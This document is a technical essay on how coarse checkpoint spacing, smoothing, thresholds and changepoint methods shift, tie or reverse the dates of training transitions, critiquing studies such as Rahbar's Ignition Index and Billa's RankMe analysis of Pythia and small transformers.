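Researchers smooth noisy signals and often require a change to last for several checkpoints before they count it. Both practices reduce false alarms but can also shift the estimated date of the change. The table below shows their effect on a sudden, permanent jump between steps 4,000 and 5,000 when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A centred five-checkpoint average replaces each value with the mean of that value, the two before it and the two after it, while a trailing average uses the current value and the four before it.

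| Rule | Date assigned |
|---|---|
| No smoothing, first checkpoint above the threshold | 5,000 |
| Centred average of five, threshold halfway up the jump | 5,000 |
| Centred average of five, threshold at 10% of the jump | 3,000 |
| Centred average of five, threshold at 90% of the jump | 7,000 |
| Trailing average of five, threshold halfway up | 7,000 |
| Three consecutive checkpoints above, dated to the first | 5,000 |
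| Same rule, with one noisy value below the threshold at step 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Three consecutive checkpoints above, dated to the last | 7,000 |
| Trailing average of five, then three consecutive, dated to the last | 9,000 |

A centred average with a low threshold dates the jump to step 3,000, at least 1,000 steps before it happened, because the average at step 3,000 includes the value at step 5,000. This combination can therefore produce a false early warning. A trailing average never uses later checkpoints, so it can't produce an early date of this kind, but its dates are consistently late.

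These shifts are predictable for a clean jump, so one could subtract them. The noisy value at step 7,000 is harder to correct for, since nobody knows in advance where such a value will fall. At this spacing, a rule that needs three consecutive checkpoints also misses any change that reverses within 2,000 steps, and it is guaranteed to detect only changes that last at least 3,000.

The number of training steps in a five-checkpoint window varies with the gaps between checkpoints. In the Pythia schedule, a window centred on step 512, where gaps roughly double, runs from step 128 to step 2,000. It extends 384 steps back and 1,488 forward, so the average draws mostly on later training. A window centred on step 10,000 extends 2,000 steps each way.

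### Algorithms that count checkpoints

Changepoint algorithms cut a series of measurements into segments. In the simplest version, they choose the cuts that minimise the sum of the squared distances between each value and the mean of its segment, plus a fixed penalty for each cut. PELT, a common choice, finds the best set of cuts exactly and saves time by discarding candidates that can no longer be part of it.

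Users normally set a minimum segment length so that one outlier can't form its own segment. With a minimum of three checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0, the earliest possible boundary is step 3,000, and two boundaries must be at least 3,000 steps apart. A spike at a single checkpoint must share a segment with at least two neighbours, so the edge of that segment may be 2,000 steps from the spike.

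In their usual form, these algorithms receive a list of values without the training steps they came from, so they treat every gap as equal. For example, a signal might rise by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next across 19 checkpoints, saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. This signal has no transition, but an algorithm that has to make one cut based on the mean will put it in the middle of the list, at step 256 or 512, because that best separates the low values from the high ones. The checkpoint schedule also determines the date if the signal instead rises by the same amount at every step and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, but the cut then falls near step 72,000.

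The penalty is meant to prevent such cuts, but a large enough steady rise can still produce one. Comparing the fit with that of a smooth trend is a better safeguard.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words. Using pairs of sentences from 67 grammatical categories, they tracked the gap between the model's scores for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence in each pair. They then applied two changepoint methods to irregularly spaced checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800. Their CUSUM method picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average gap after it and the average gap before it. Both averages give each checkpoint equal weight, so the early steps count for more because the team saved more checkpoints there.

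CUSUM in this form also favours the ends of the series. With T checkpoints and independent noise of size σ in each, the difference between the two averages has noise of

σ√(1/t + 1/(T − t))

after checkpoint number t. For 30 checkpoints this is 0.73σ after the second and 0.37σ after the fifteenth, so noise alone is more likely to produce the largest difference near an end. Manna and colleagues excluded a small fraction of checkpoints at the edges, which helps. Even so, of the 23 categories they list as early and lastingly wrong, CUSUM dates 15 to step 350 or step 1,250, the second and third checkpoints. Some of those early dates may be real, but the method would also produce early dates without an early change.

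Their other method, from the ruptures software library, looks for changes in the distribution of the same signal, and the two methods often disagree. For questions that extract a word from inside another question, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. In the nine categories where the model learned the correct preference late, the average is step 20,367 for CUSUM and step 6,994 for ruptures. Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it distinguished their groups of categories more clearly. But they had defined those groups by whether the preference was right early and late in training, so agreement with the groups is weak evidence that the dates are accurate.

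The boundary dates from ruptures in their tables take only five values, from 3,450 to 9,750. The cause is unclear, but some changepoint software can be set to consider only every fifth measurement as a possible boundary, which would produce this kind of pattern. With measurements 1,000 steps apart, that setting alone could move a boundary by 2,500 steps.

### The Ignition Index

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to the 19 Pythia checkpoints listed above, with a minimum segment length of three. The index is based on an idea from consciousness research that a stimulus becomes available to the whole brain all at once or not at all. To look for something similar in language models, Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties from each layer's activations, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across layers. The index is the steepness of this curve,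 capped at 300. A high value means a property becomes readable abruptly at a particular depth.

PELT placed one boundary at step 256 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where the mean index was 39.57 before the boundary and 66.02 after. It found no boundary for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Rahbar concludes that the smaller model goes through a transition well before it forms induction heads, which the paper places at about step 2,000.

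If the algorithm placed the boundary correctly, "step 256" means the change happened between steps 128 and 256. This interval is only 128 steps long, but the step count doubles across it. If the algorithm misplaced the boundary by one checkpoint in either direction, the range widens to between steps 64 and 512. Pythia has no other public checkpoints in this range that could narrow it. The minimum segment length also excludes every boundary after step 32,000, so the algorithm could not have correctly dated a change in the last three-quarters of training.

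The size of the change depends heavily on one checkpoint. The index peaks near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of fitting curves to noisy data, since the training analysis used only 200 sentences per task. Ten checkpoints fall at or after the boundary. If their mean is 66.02 and one of them is about 300, the other nine average about 40, the same as before the boundary. From step 4,000 the index mostly stays between 10 and 30, lower than at the start. Rahbar describes a sharp rise at step 256 itself, so something may have happened there, but the values don't show a lasting increase. A simple test would be to rerun PELT without step 1,000 and see whether it still finds the boundary.

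PELT found no boundary in the larger model, but the signal is too volatile for this to be good evidence that nothing happened. The model's index is between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and close to zero from step 4,000 on, a much bigger difference than the one PELT detected in the smaller model. Rahbar also attributes the extreme early values to fitting artefacts.

The size of the lead over induction heads depends on what counts as their formation. Rahbar credits the figure of step 2,000 to Olsson and colleagues, but each of their steps covered about half as many tokens as one of Pythia's. The table compares the candidate dates, in Pythia's steps, with the 19 checkpoints.

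| What counts as formation | Step in Pythia | First of the 19 checkpoints to include it | Checkpoints after step 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rise in prefix matching, from Aoyama and colleagues' formula | about 390 | 512 | 1 |
| Window in Olsson and colleagues' technical details | 480 to 1,430 | 512 to 2,000 | 1 to 3 |
| Window in their main text | 1,190 to 2,380 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 3 to 4 |
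| Induction circuit at its final size | about 2,860 | 4,000 | 4 |

The change in the index precedes the completed induction-head circuit even if PELT misplaced the change by two checkpoints. It precedes the start of induction-head formation by only 134 to 262 steps, so an error of one checkpoint would remove the lead. The start is the fairer comparison because Rahbar's boundary also marks the beginning of a change. None of these formation dates comes from measuring induction heads in the 410-million-parameter model, and the first relies on a formula fitted to other networks. The claim of an order-of-magnitude lead is therefore not established. Measuring the prefix-matching score at the same 19 checkpoints would test it much more directly.

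### Moving the threshold

When a boundary is dated by the step at which a curve crosses a threshold, the date depends on the threshold chosen, even with a checkpoint at every step. On a logistic curve that takes 4,000 steps to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the 90 per cent threshold is crossed 2,000 steps after the halfway point, and the 98 per cent threshold about 3,500 steps after it. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the choice among these thresholds affects the date more than the spacing does.

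Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) published a sensitivity analysis for such a threshold in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained a network to move a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on a square grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. Training passed through recognisable phases. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability. In phase 2b, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way. In phase 3, the mouse goes straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

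To date these phases, Elliott and colleagues measured the distance between the network's action probabilities in all 14,520 possible positions and the nearest set of probabilities that fits the phase exactly. They counted the network as in the phase when this distance fell below a fraction δ of its maximum possible value, and set δ to 0.15. They then varied δ and recorded the median number of checkpoints between the starts of consecutive phases.

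Between phase 2b and phase 3, this number stayed within 25 per cent of its original value for δ from 0.08 to 0.16. Between phase 1 and phase 2b, it grew as δ fell, by up to 43 per cent at δ = 0.085, and stayed within 10 per cent only for δ from 0.12 to 0.16. Above 0.16, the detector places phase 2b too early because the threshold is larger than the distance between the two phases. Below 0.05, it finds no phases at all. The analysis includes only runs in which all three phases appear, so the median comes from fewer runs as δ falls.

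The checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, so a 43 per cent increase in the number of checkpoints between two phases is a larger percentage increase in steps. Suppose phase 2b originally begins at four times the step at which phase 1 begins. If the start of phase 1 stays fixed and there are 43 per cent more checkpoints between the two starts, phase 2b begins at 4^1.43, or about 7.3, times that step, and the number of steps between them more than doubles. In the same example, the 10 per cent variation in the stable range becomes about 20 per cent when measured in steps.

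This affects the study's main conclusion less. Elliott and colleagues compare the local learning coefficient inside each phase, where moving the edges changes little, and find that it rises from phase to phase. But anyone using the phase boundaries as dates would need to report them for several values of δ. The chosen value of 0.15 is also close to the limit of 0.16, so there is little room to loosen the threshold.

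### Boundaries placed by eye

Some researchers look at several curves together and mark where a new stage seems to begin. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, did this for one-layer transformers that learn to sort lists of ten numbers. Their standard model, which has two attention heads, first learns to sort, then goes through a stage in which the heads handle overlapping ranges of numbers, and finally divides the numbers between the heads. To place the boundaries, they looked for visible changes in the loss, in two measures of complexity and in heatmaps of what each head does. They required some combination of these changes at each boundary, but the combination could vary.

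They also note that placing boundaries only at the minima and maxima of the curves would have eliminated the overlapping stage, because the loss and the local learning coefficient are fairly constant during it. The choice of rule can therefore change both the number and the timing of the transitions a study reports.

Inspection has an advantage when a change barely shows in the summary measures. In a model with three heads, Urdshals and Urdshals found that one head switched from copying numbers to suppressing them at around step 5,859. The switch was visible in the heatmaps and coincided with a fall in the loss on lists unlike those used in training, but none of the other measures showed it.

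No formula gives the uncertainty of a boundary placed by eye. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and a reader is unsure by one checkpoint in either direction, the possible choices span 2,000 steps. The transition could also have happened in the 1,000 steps before the earliest choice, which makes the full range 3,000 steps. If several people mark the same curves independently, using the same time axis, the spread of their dates gives at least a rough measure of the error.

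## How coarse checkpoints create ties, hide leads and invent them

Two detectors applied to the same checkpoints miss the same stretches of training, so some of their errors cancel when a researcher subtracts one date from the other. The size of the remaining error depends on the gap between checkpoints, the true lag and where the checkpoints fall.

### The probability of a tie

Suppose one change comes d steps before another, checkpoints are G steps apart, and a researcher dates each change to the first checkpoint that shows it. Let u be the number of steps from the last checkpoint to the first change. Because teams fix their schedules in advance, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to G. The second change comes at u + d and gets the same date if u + d is no larger than G. For any lag shorter than the gap,

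P(tie) = (G − d)/G = 1 − d/G.

For the earlier example, with a lag of 300 steps and a gap of 1,000, this gives 70 per cent. No placement of the checkpoints gives the true lag there. (The average over many placements is 300, but a single run has only one.)

| Gap in steps | Chance that a 300-step lag ties | Recorded lag otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 300 |
| 400 | 25% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 |
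| 2,500 | 88% | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 10,000 |

A lag longer than the gap between checkpoints can't appear as a tie, but the checkpoints still round it to a multiple of that gap. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the longest lead Xu found in modular arithmetic, 1,600 steps, would appear as 1,000 steps in 40 per cent of checkpoint placements and as 2,000 in the rest.

A tie means that the two changes happened less than one checkpoint gap apart, in either order. That gap is 50 steps in the small models of Olsson and colleagues and 1,000 steps on most of Pythia's schedule. Short lags are more likely to tie than long ones, so a tie is mild evidence for a short lag. If every lag of up to 1,000 steps in either direction was equally likely beforehand, and the gap G is 1,000 steps, the chance that two tied changes are more than x steps apart is (1 − x/G)², which is 49 per cent for 300 steps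 and 25 per cent for 500.

With logarithmic spacing the same argument applies to ratios. If the second change comes at ρ times the step of the first, and each checkpoint comes at r times the step of the last, then

P(tie) = 1 − ln ρ / ln r,

provided the first change is equally likely to fall anywhere in its gap on a logarithmic axis. Two changes 30 per cent apart (ρ = 1.3) tie 62 per cent of the time when checkpoints double. In the other 38 per cent, the recorded ratio is 2. With 10 per cent spacing they never tie, and the recorded ratio is 1.21 or 1.33.

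Pythia mixes the two kinds of spacing, so whether two changes tie depends on when they happen. Changes at steps 260 and 500 tie, although the network has trained for almost twice as long by the second. If one change comes 30 per cent later than another, the two tie when the first falls between steps 1,000 and 1,538. After about step 3,080 such a pair can't tie, because a checkpoint always falls between the two changes.

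### The same problem in economics

Economists have known for decades that coarse sampling can make a delayed influence look immediate. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that one series causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what all other information allows. He called the causality instantaneous if the present value of the first series also helps. He warned that if one series influences another after one unit of time, but the analyst has readings only every two units, the test will suggest instantaneous causality where there is none, because the readings that would show the delay are missing. A relationship that looks instantaneous in quarterly data may have a clear direction in monthly data.

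Researchers still give this warning. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) write that when one variable seems to affect another instantly, it is often a sign that the sampling rate is too low. *seq2cause* (2026), which presents a method for event sequences, adds logging resolution and batching to the usual reasons events seem simultaneous.

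Suppose signal A moves by an independent random amount at every step, and signal B repeats each of A's moves d steps later. A researcher with values only every G steps, where G is larger than d, can compare only the total movement in each gap. Of B's moves in a gap, G − d repeat moves that A made in the same gap, and d repeat moves from the gap before. The correlation between the two signals' changes is therefore 1 − d/G within the same gap and d/G at a delay of one gap. The first value is also the chance that two randomly timed events d steps apart fall in the same gap and appear tied. With a lag of 300 steps and a gap of 1,000, the researcher finds a simultaneous correlation of 0.7 and a lagged one of 0.3, even though B made every move exactly 300 steps after A.

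Breitung and Swanson (2001), in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models*, studied what happens as the sampling interval grows without limit. They distinguish averaging over each interval from skip-sampling, which keeps only one value per interval, as saving checkpoints does. When changes accumulate, as in the example, skip-sampling turns the lagged relationship into a correlation within the same interval. When a signal stays around a fixed level and its past values soon stop affecting it, skip-sampling can remove the relationship altogether, because the remaining values of A are no longer related to any of the remaining values of B.

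Coarse data can also make unrelated series look related. Breitung and Swanson give an example in which two unrelated series both influence a third. In the averaged data, the two become correlated once the analyst controls for the third. The same could happen to someone who studies two internal measures from one checkpoint to the next while controlling for accuracy.

These results are a better guide to the direction of the error in training data than to its size. In the simulations, the limit was a good approximation even at short intervals when the series had little memory. When each value retained 80 per cent of the previous one, the limit became accurate only at intervals as long as 500. Training signals have long memory because each update barely changes the weights. Economists can also estimate a relationship from hundreds of fluctuations, whereas a training run usually contains only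 one transition of each kind.

### Small lags recorded as large ones

Coarse checkpoints can exaggerate a lag as well as hide it. Suppose two changes occur at steps 1,990 and 2,010, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. The first change is recorded at step 2,000 and the second at 3,000, so a 20-step lag appears as 1,000 steps. A checkpoint falls between two changes 20 steps apart only 2 per cent of the time, but a study comparing two detectors on 50 separate transitions with such lags would include about one case on average.

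The distortion can be much larger where checkpoints are far apart. On the schedule that Rahbar used, changes at steps 63,990 and 64,010 would be dated to steps 64,000 and 143,000, more than half the run apart.

Even here the order is right, and two detectors of this kind can never reverse it, though they can date both signals to the same checkpoint. Suppose signal A passes its chosen level at step a, signal B passes its own at step b, a is no later than b, and both signals stay past their levels afterwards. Each signal's date is the first checkpoint at or after the step where it passes its level. Every checkpoint at or after b is also at or after a, so A's date can't be later than B's.

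The proof doesn't depend on the spacing, so it holds for any checkpoint schedule, however irregular. A recorded lead between two such detectors shows which signal passed its level first, but gives little information about how long before. But the proof assumes that both detectors use the same checkpoints and the same dating rule, that each signal stays past its level after crossing it, that each detector uses only the value measured at each checkpoint, and that noise is too small to push that value across the level. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

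### How the order gets reversed

A signal that passes its level and then falls back can be dated later than a signal it preceded. Suppose A passes at step 4,200, drops below at step 4,800 and returns for good at step 5,600, while B passes at step 4,700 and stays. The checkpoint at step 5,000 shows only B above its level, so B is dated to step 5,000 and A to step 6,000, although A passed first by 500 steps. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports drops of this kind in runs whose test accuracy falls below 95 per cent again long after grokking. The study scanned its runs every 100 steps and used the first time accuracy reached 95 per cent, because testing each point on its own would have counted some late checkpoints as coming before the transition. Using the first crossing handles late relapses, but it still misses a crossing that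 reverses between two checkpoints.

Interpolation can also reverse the order of two transitions. Suppose A jumps from 0 to 0.6 at step 4,100, B jumps from 0 to 1 at step 4,900, and both have a threshold of 0.5. A straight line between the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000 puts A's crossing at step 4,833 and B's at step 4,500. B seems to lead by 333 steps when it really followed A by 800 steps.

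Coarse checkpoints tend to make a minimum look early relative to a crossing. If a curve is symmetric around its lowest point, the checkpoint with the lowest value is the one nearest the true minimum, and it is as likely to be early as late. A crossing is dated to the first checkpoint after it, which is always late, by half a gap on average. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a minimum at step 4,100 is dated to 4,000 and a crossing at step 4,020 is dated to 5,000, so the minimum seems to lead by 1,000 steps when it actually came 80 steps later.

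Differences in how researchers report dates can be enough to create a false lead. If a change happens between checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000, one researcher might report 4,000, the last checkpoint without it, another the midpoint, 4,500, and a third 5,000, the first checkpoint with it. Comparing their dates would give false leads of 500 or 1,000 steps. Smoothing and persistence rules can create larger ones. The rules compared earlier gave dates from 3,000 to 9,000 for a single jump between those checkpoints, so two signals that jump together could seem 6,000 steps apart under different rules.

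Smoothing two signals in the same way can still reverse their order if their thresholds differ. Suppose A jumps between steps 4,000 and 5,000, B jumps between 5,000 and 6,000, and both are smoothed with a centred average of five checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. The average spreads each jump over several checkpoints. If A's threshold is 90 per cent of its jump and B's is 10 per cent, A is dated near the end of its spread, at step 7,000, and B at the start of its own, at step 4,000, so B appears to come first.

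### Loss curves against checkpoint measures

The most common mismatch is between a loss logged throughout training and an internal measure computed only at checkpoints. Suppose the loss is logged every 10 steps and the internal measure is computed every 1,000. On average, a change is recorded 5 steps late in the loss and 500 steps late in the internal measure, which makes the loss appear to change 495 steps earlier than it should relative to the internal measure, or about half a checkpoint interval. If both change at the same step, the loss appears to lead 99 per cent of the time.

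The bias can reverse the recorded order even when the internal change really comes first. If it comes 300 steps before the change in the loss, the recorded order is wrong in 69 per cent of placements, tied in 1 per cent and right in 30 per cent. Using only the loss values at the checkpoints would turn all the wrong answers into ties, which would make the comparison more reliable but no more informative.

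Huth and Abergel (2011), in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships*, examined the same bias in financial markets, where researchers often conclude that heavily traded assets lead the others. They simulated two prices that move together with no lag and sampled each at random times, one more often than the other. Filling the gaps between samples with the last known price made the more frequently sampled series appear to lead. For real markets, they therefore used an estimator that needs no filling because it pairs two price changes whenever their time intervals overlap. Heavily traded assets still tended to lead, which suggests that sampling alone did not produce the leads.

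That estimator needs thousands of price changes. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, 2026) show a simpler way to use a finely logged loss for a single transition. They studied a public series of 500 checkpoints from a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. The network solves the task with an algorithm that resembles multiplying complex numbers, using five main frequencies. For each frequency, they measured how strongly one part of the network distorts small circles into ellipses. Exact complex multiplication keeps circles circular, so it would score zero.

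They asked whether this distortion settles before the network starts to generalise. The test loss was available every 10 epochs, but the checkpoints were 100 epochs apart. They defined the onset of generalisation as the point where the test loss had fallen by 5 per cent of its full range after memorisation, which was epoch 2,390. The nearest checkpoint, at epoch 2,400, could include changes that came after the onset, so they used the last checkpoint before the onset, at epoch 2,300. They fixed this cutoff from the loss curves before they looked at the distortion.

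This choice is conservative because it works against the claim that the distortion changed first. For any claimed lead, the latest possible time of the first change should likewise be no later than the earliest possible time of the second. Here the distortion must have changed by epoch 2,300, and the loss crossed its threshold between epochs 2,380 and 2,390. However, a real lead of less than 100 epochs may fail this test.

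Fuentes and colleagues required at least four of the five frequencies to complete at least 60 per cent of their total change, measured from the start of training to epoch 40,000. By epoch 2,300, four had completed between 75 and 96 per cent. The fifth also passed, but its total change was so small (0.0035) that, as they note, percentages of it mean little. Using the nearest checkpoint instead would have changed the percentages for the other four by less than half a percentage point. The median distortion had fallen from 0.94 to 0.49 by epoch 200, on its way to 0.39, so the lead lasted many checkpoint intervals. The choice of checkpoint would matter more for a shorter lead. The order comes from one training run, and they don't claim that the early change causes the later one.

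### Agreement by chance

Two detectors can also agree by accident. Suppose that each picks one of K checkpoints, with all K equally likely and neither choice affecting the other. Of the K² possible pairs of dates, K are exact ties and 2(K − 1) are one checkpoint apart, so

P(within one checkpoint) = (3K − 2)/K².

| Possible dates | Chance of an exact tie | Chance of falling within one checkpoint |
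|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 154 | 0.6% | 2% |

K should be the number of dates that were plausible before anyone looked at the results, which can be much smaller than the number of checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, but nobody expects induction heads to form at step 120,000. If two early changes were equally likely to fall on any of the five checkpoints from step 512 to step 4,000, and could not fall elsewhere, they would be within one checkpoint of each other by chance 52 per cent of the time. If each change instead had a 50 per cent chance of falling on one of those five and was otherwise equally likely to fall on any of the other 149, that figure would be about 14 per cent, still seven times the figure for 154 equally likely dates.

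The detector can also reduce the number of possible dates. Rahbar's changepoint algorithm ran on 19 checkpoints, but its minimum segment length of three left only 14 places for a boundary. If the algorithm were forced to place one boundary in a second, unrelated signal, that boundary would fall within one checkpoint of the first about 20 per cent of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints on this schedule are roughly a factor of two apart, so agreement within one checkpoint is also a loose standard.

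Comparing more detectors makes it more likely that two will agree by chance. With five unrelated detectors and 19 equally likely dates, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least two of the detectors' dates will fall on the same or adjacent checkpoints. If five detectors are tried and only the two that agree are reported, their agreement is almost no evidence that they are related, unless that pair was chosen in advance.

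Repeating the experiment helps only if the dates would vary between runs when the changes are unconnected. With 10 possible dates, unrelated detectors agree in all three independent runs about 2 per cent of the time. But if one change always comes just after warmup and the other comes at about the same point for a different reason, their dates will agree in every run. The repetitions then show that both dates are stable but give no evidence about whether the changes are connected.

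The formula also assumes that the detectors are unrelated. Hong and Hong argue that several measures of their Shakespeare model change together, and treat this as converging evidence for a genuine transition. The measures include word length, the variety of incorrect words, and two statistics on how correct words are distributed. All of them describe the same generated text, and the two statistics test the same counts against the same random pattern. A burst of correct words in the output should therefore change all of them. Their agreement makes it less likely that one calculation is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of a transition than agreement between, for example, the text and a measure of the weights.

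### Collapsing representations and new abilities

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) compared internal and behavioural dates in 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size. Six transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million weights, each learned eight tasks at once, and each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa classes five tasks as easy: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing two numbers, and parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones). The three hard tasks are addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication.

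The internal signal is RankMe, the effective rank of the final layer's activations on 200 examples of a task. It falls sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovers. Billa dates this collapse to the checkpoint with the lowest RankMe in the first 10,000 steps, and dates the acquisition of a task to the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50 per cent accuracy. The collapse counts as a precursor if its date is earlier. Checkpoints are 100 steps apart up to step 10,000, 500 apart up to step 50,000 and 2,000 apart after that.

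On the hard tasks at the middle level, the collapse came before acquisition in all 54 cases (three tasks, six model sizes and three random seeds). Checkpoint spacing can't account for this, because in the main runs no model acquired any of these tasks before step 2,600, at least 16 checkpoint gaps after the collapse period ended. For three of the sizes, Billa computed RankMe at fewer checkpoints than accuracy, and estimates that this could move the RankMe minimum by a few hundred steps, far less than the lead.

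The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them. Every task collapses in the first 1,000 steps, so any task that takes several thousand steps to learn must be learned after its collapse. A second table in the paper gives a rate of 89 per cent for the medium and large models, which would fit one exception among nine combinations of hard task and level. The easiest multiplication problems are a likely candidate, since the large model learned them at step 500.

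The result also depends on what counts as acquiring a task. Billa also dated acquisition by the log-probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy. With the threshold at a quarter of the eventual rise in log-probability, the collapse was never a precursor, at any size. At half of the rise, the precursor rate ranged from 100 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the large one. Billa objects that accuracy is still between 0 and 15 per cent at these points, so the model can't yet do the task. This is a good reason to prefer accuracy for questions about usable abilities. The collapse therefore comes before the model can do the task, but often after it has begun to improve.

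On easy tasks, the larger models showed no precursors. Billa describes this result in two ways, saying that models acquire easy tasks during the collapse and that the internal and behavioural changes happen simultaneously. The first description puts acquisition before the minimum, whereas the second would require acquisition and the minimum to coincide.

There are good grounds for the first description. The collapse comes at about the same time in all the models, while the larger ones learn easy tasks sooner. At the middle level, copying takes 700 steps in the smallest model and 400 in the largest. At some size, then, models should learn a task before RankMe reaches its minimum. If accuracy passes 50 per cent and RankMe keeps falling for several more checkpoints, acquisition came first, and denser checkpoints would not change that. The dating rules also make the collapse more likely to look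 like a precursor. Billa compares a minimum with a crossing, which makes the collapse appear earlier relative to acquisition by half a checkpoint gap on average. Even so, the larger models show no precursor on easy tasks.

It is harder to show that two events happened at the same time. Suppose accuracy first passes 50 per cent at the checkpoint at step 400, where RankMe is also lowest. Accuracy crossed 50 per cent between steps 300 and 400, and RankMe reached its minimum between steps 300 and 500. The minimum could therefore have come up to 100 steps before the crossing or up to 200 steps after it. A lead of 100 steps would be a quarter of the training so far. On a hard task learned at step 4,000, the same proportion would be 1,000 steps, or ten checkpoints. A lead that grew in proportion to learning time would therefore be obvious on hard tasks but could be missed on easy ones. The dates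 could also agree by chance in such a short period. If each were equally likely to fall on any of the nine checkpoints from step 200 to step 1,000, independently of the other, they would be within one checkpoint of each other 31 per cent of the time.

Precursors may be missing on easy tasks partly because RankMe was computed too rarely. Billa computed it at every checkpoint in the two smallest models, but at only 126 of 256 in the medium and large ones. A timing error of a few hundred steps doesn't matter for hard tasks, but these larger models take only that long to learn to copy. Computing RankMe at each of the first ten checkpoints would remove this problem, and saving a checkpoint every 10 steps for the first 1,000 steps would show whether the remaining ties are real.

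Two of the easy tasks can't settle the question in any case, because a model can reach the threshold by guessing. A model that always answers "odd" on parity is right about half the time. One that always answers "less" when comparing two random numbers is right 49 per cent of the time with two-digit numbers, but only 45 per cent with one-digit numbers, which are equal more often. Guessing seems to affect the acquisition dates. The smallest model reaches the threshold at step 400 on two-digit comparison but only at step 1,100 on one-digit comparison, and four of the other five sizes also reach it sooner on the harder, two-digit version. Copying, reversing and sorting are better tests, since a constant guess almost never solves them.

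Billa also looked for a precursor in Pythia. The seven standard benchmarks showed none, so Billa screened seven more for an ability that emerges late and chose a logical deduction task. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe on this task is lowest at step 32 and recovers by step 1,000. Accuracy is zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, measured from step 1,000 to step 50,000.

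The order is certain, but the length of the lead depends on which endpoints are used. Accuracy first rose above zero between steps 10,000 and 50,000, so the lead over the first correct answers is between 9,000 and 49,000 steps. By the 50 per cent rule that Billa used for the small models, the lead is about 142,000 steps. Because Billa selected the task for its late emergence, an early collapse was bound to precede it.

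In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, RankMe on the same task also reached its minimum at step 32, at a similar value (6.8, against 7.8 in the larger model). Accuracy rose to 28 per cent at step 100,000 and then fell to 4 per cent. RankMe collapsed in both models before the ability appeared, but only the larger model kept the ability, so the collapse alone could not have predicted which model would keep it.

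## What runs with denser checkpoints have shown

The cleanest way to test the effect of checkpoint spacing is to save checkpoints frequently during one run, analyse them, then discard most of them and repeat the analysis. Few published studies do this. More often, researchers train a second network with more frequent checkpoints, which introduces other differences between the two runs, or they measure an extra checkpoint from the original run for another purpose.

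### A recovery inside one gap

The dip in name-choice accuracy that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia comes early, where the released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, which they call the floor, is at step 2,000 in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters and at step 1,000 in the model with 1 billion. The dip also appeared in all nine further 160-million-parameter runs they tested, which had different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Accuracy at the floor in those runs ranged from 15 to 36 per cent.

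To explain the recovery, they started with the finished 160-million-parameter model and traced one head back through training. This head suppresses the repeated (wrong) name, and in the finished model it contributes the most to the right choice.

| Step | Share of the head's attention on the second mention of the repeated name | Head's direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
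| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

Nearly all of the rise in attention falls between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and accuracy starts to recover in the same interval. The head's attention may have risen first and caused the recovery, or accuracy may have started to recover before the attention rose. These checkpoints can't show which came first, and two changes a few hundred steps apart would usually appear in the same interval.

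The date of a transition also depends on which signal is measured. At step 3,000 the head's attention is 91 per cent of its final value, but its direct effect on the score is only 22 per cent. A detector with a threshold of half the final value would date the attention to step 3,000 and the effect to step 5,000, the next checkpoint in the table. The date of the recovery also depends on the test. When the names are two tokens long, accuracy is 7.5 per cent at step 2,000 and only 27 per cent at step 3,000.

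### A second run, saved every 50 steps

The same researchers trained another 160-million-parameter model from scratch to look more closely. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to the end of training at step 10,000. The retrained model's floor is at step 2,850, 850 steps later than in the released model.

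A minimum recorded at step 2,000 could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints at 1,000 and 3,000. Step 2,850 is 850 steps after the released date but inside that range, so the two runs may agree.

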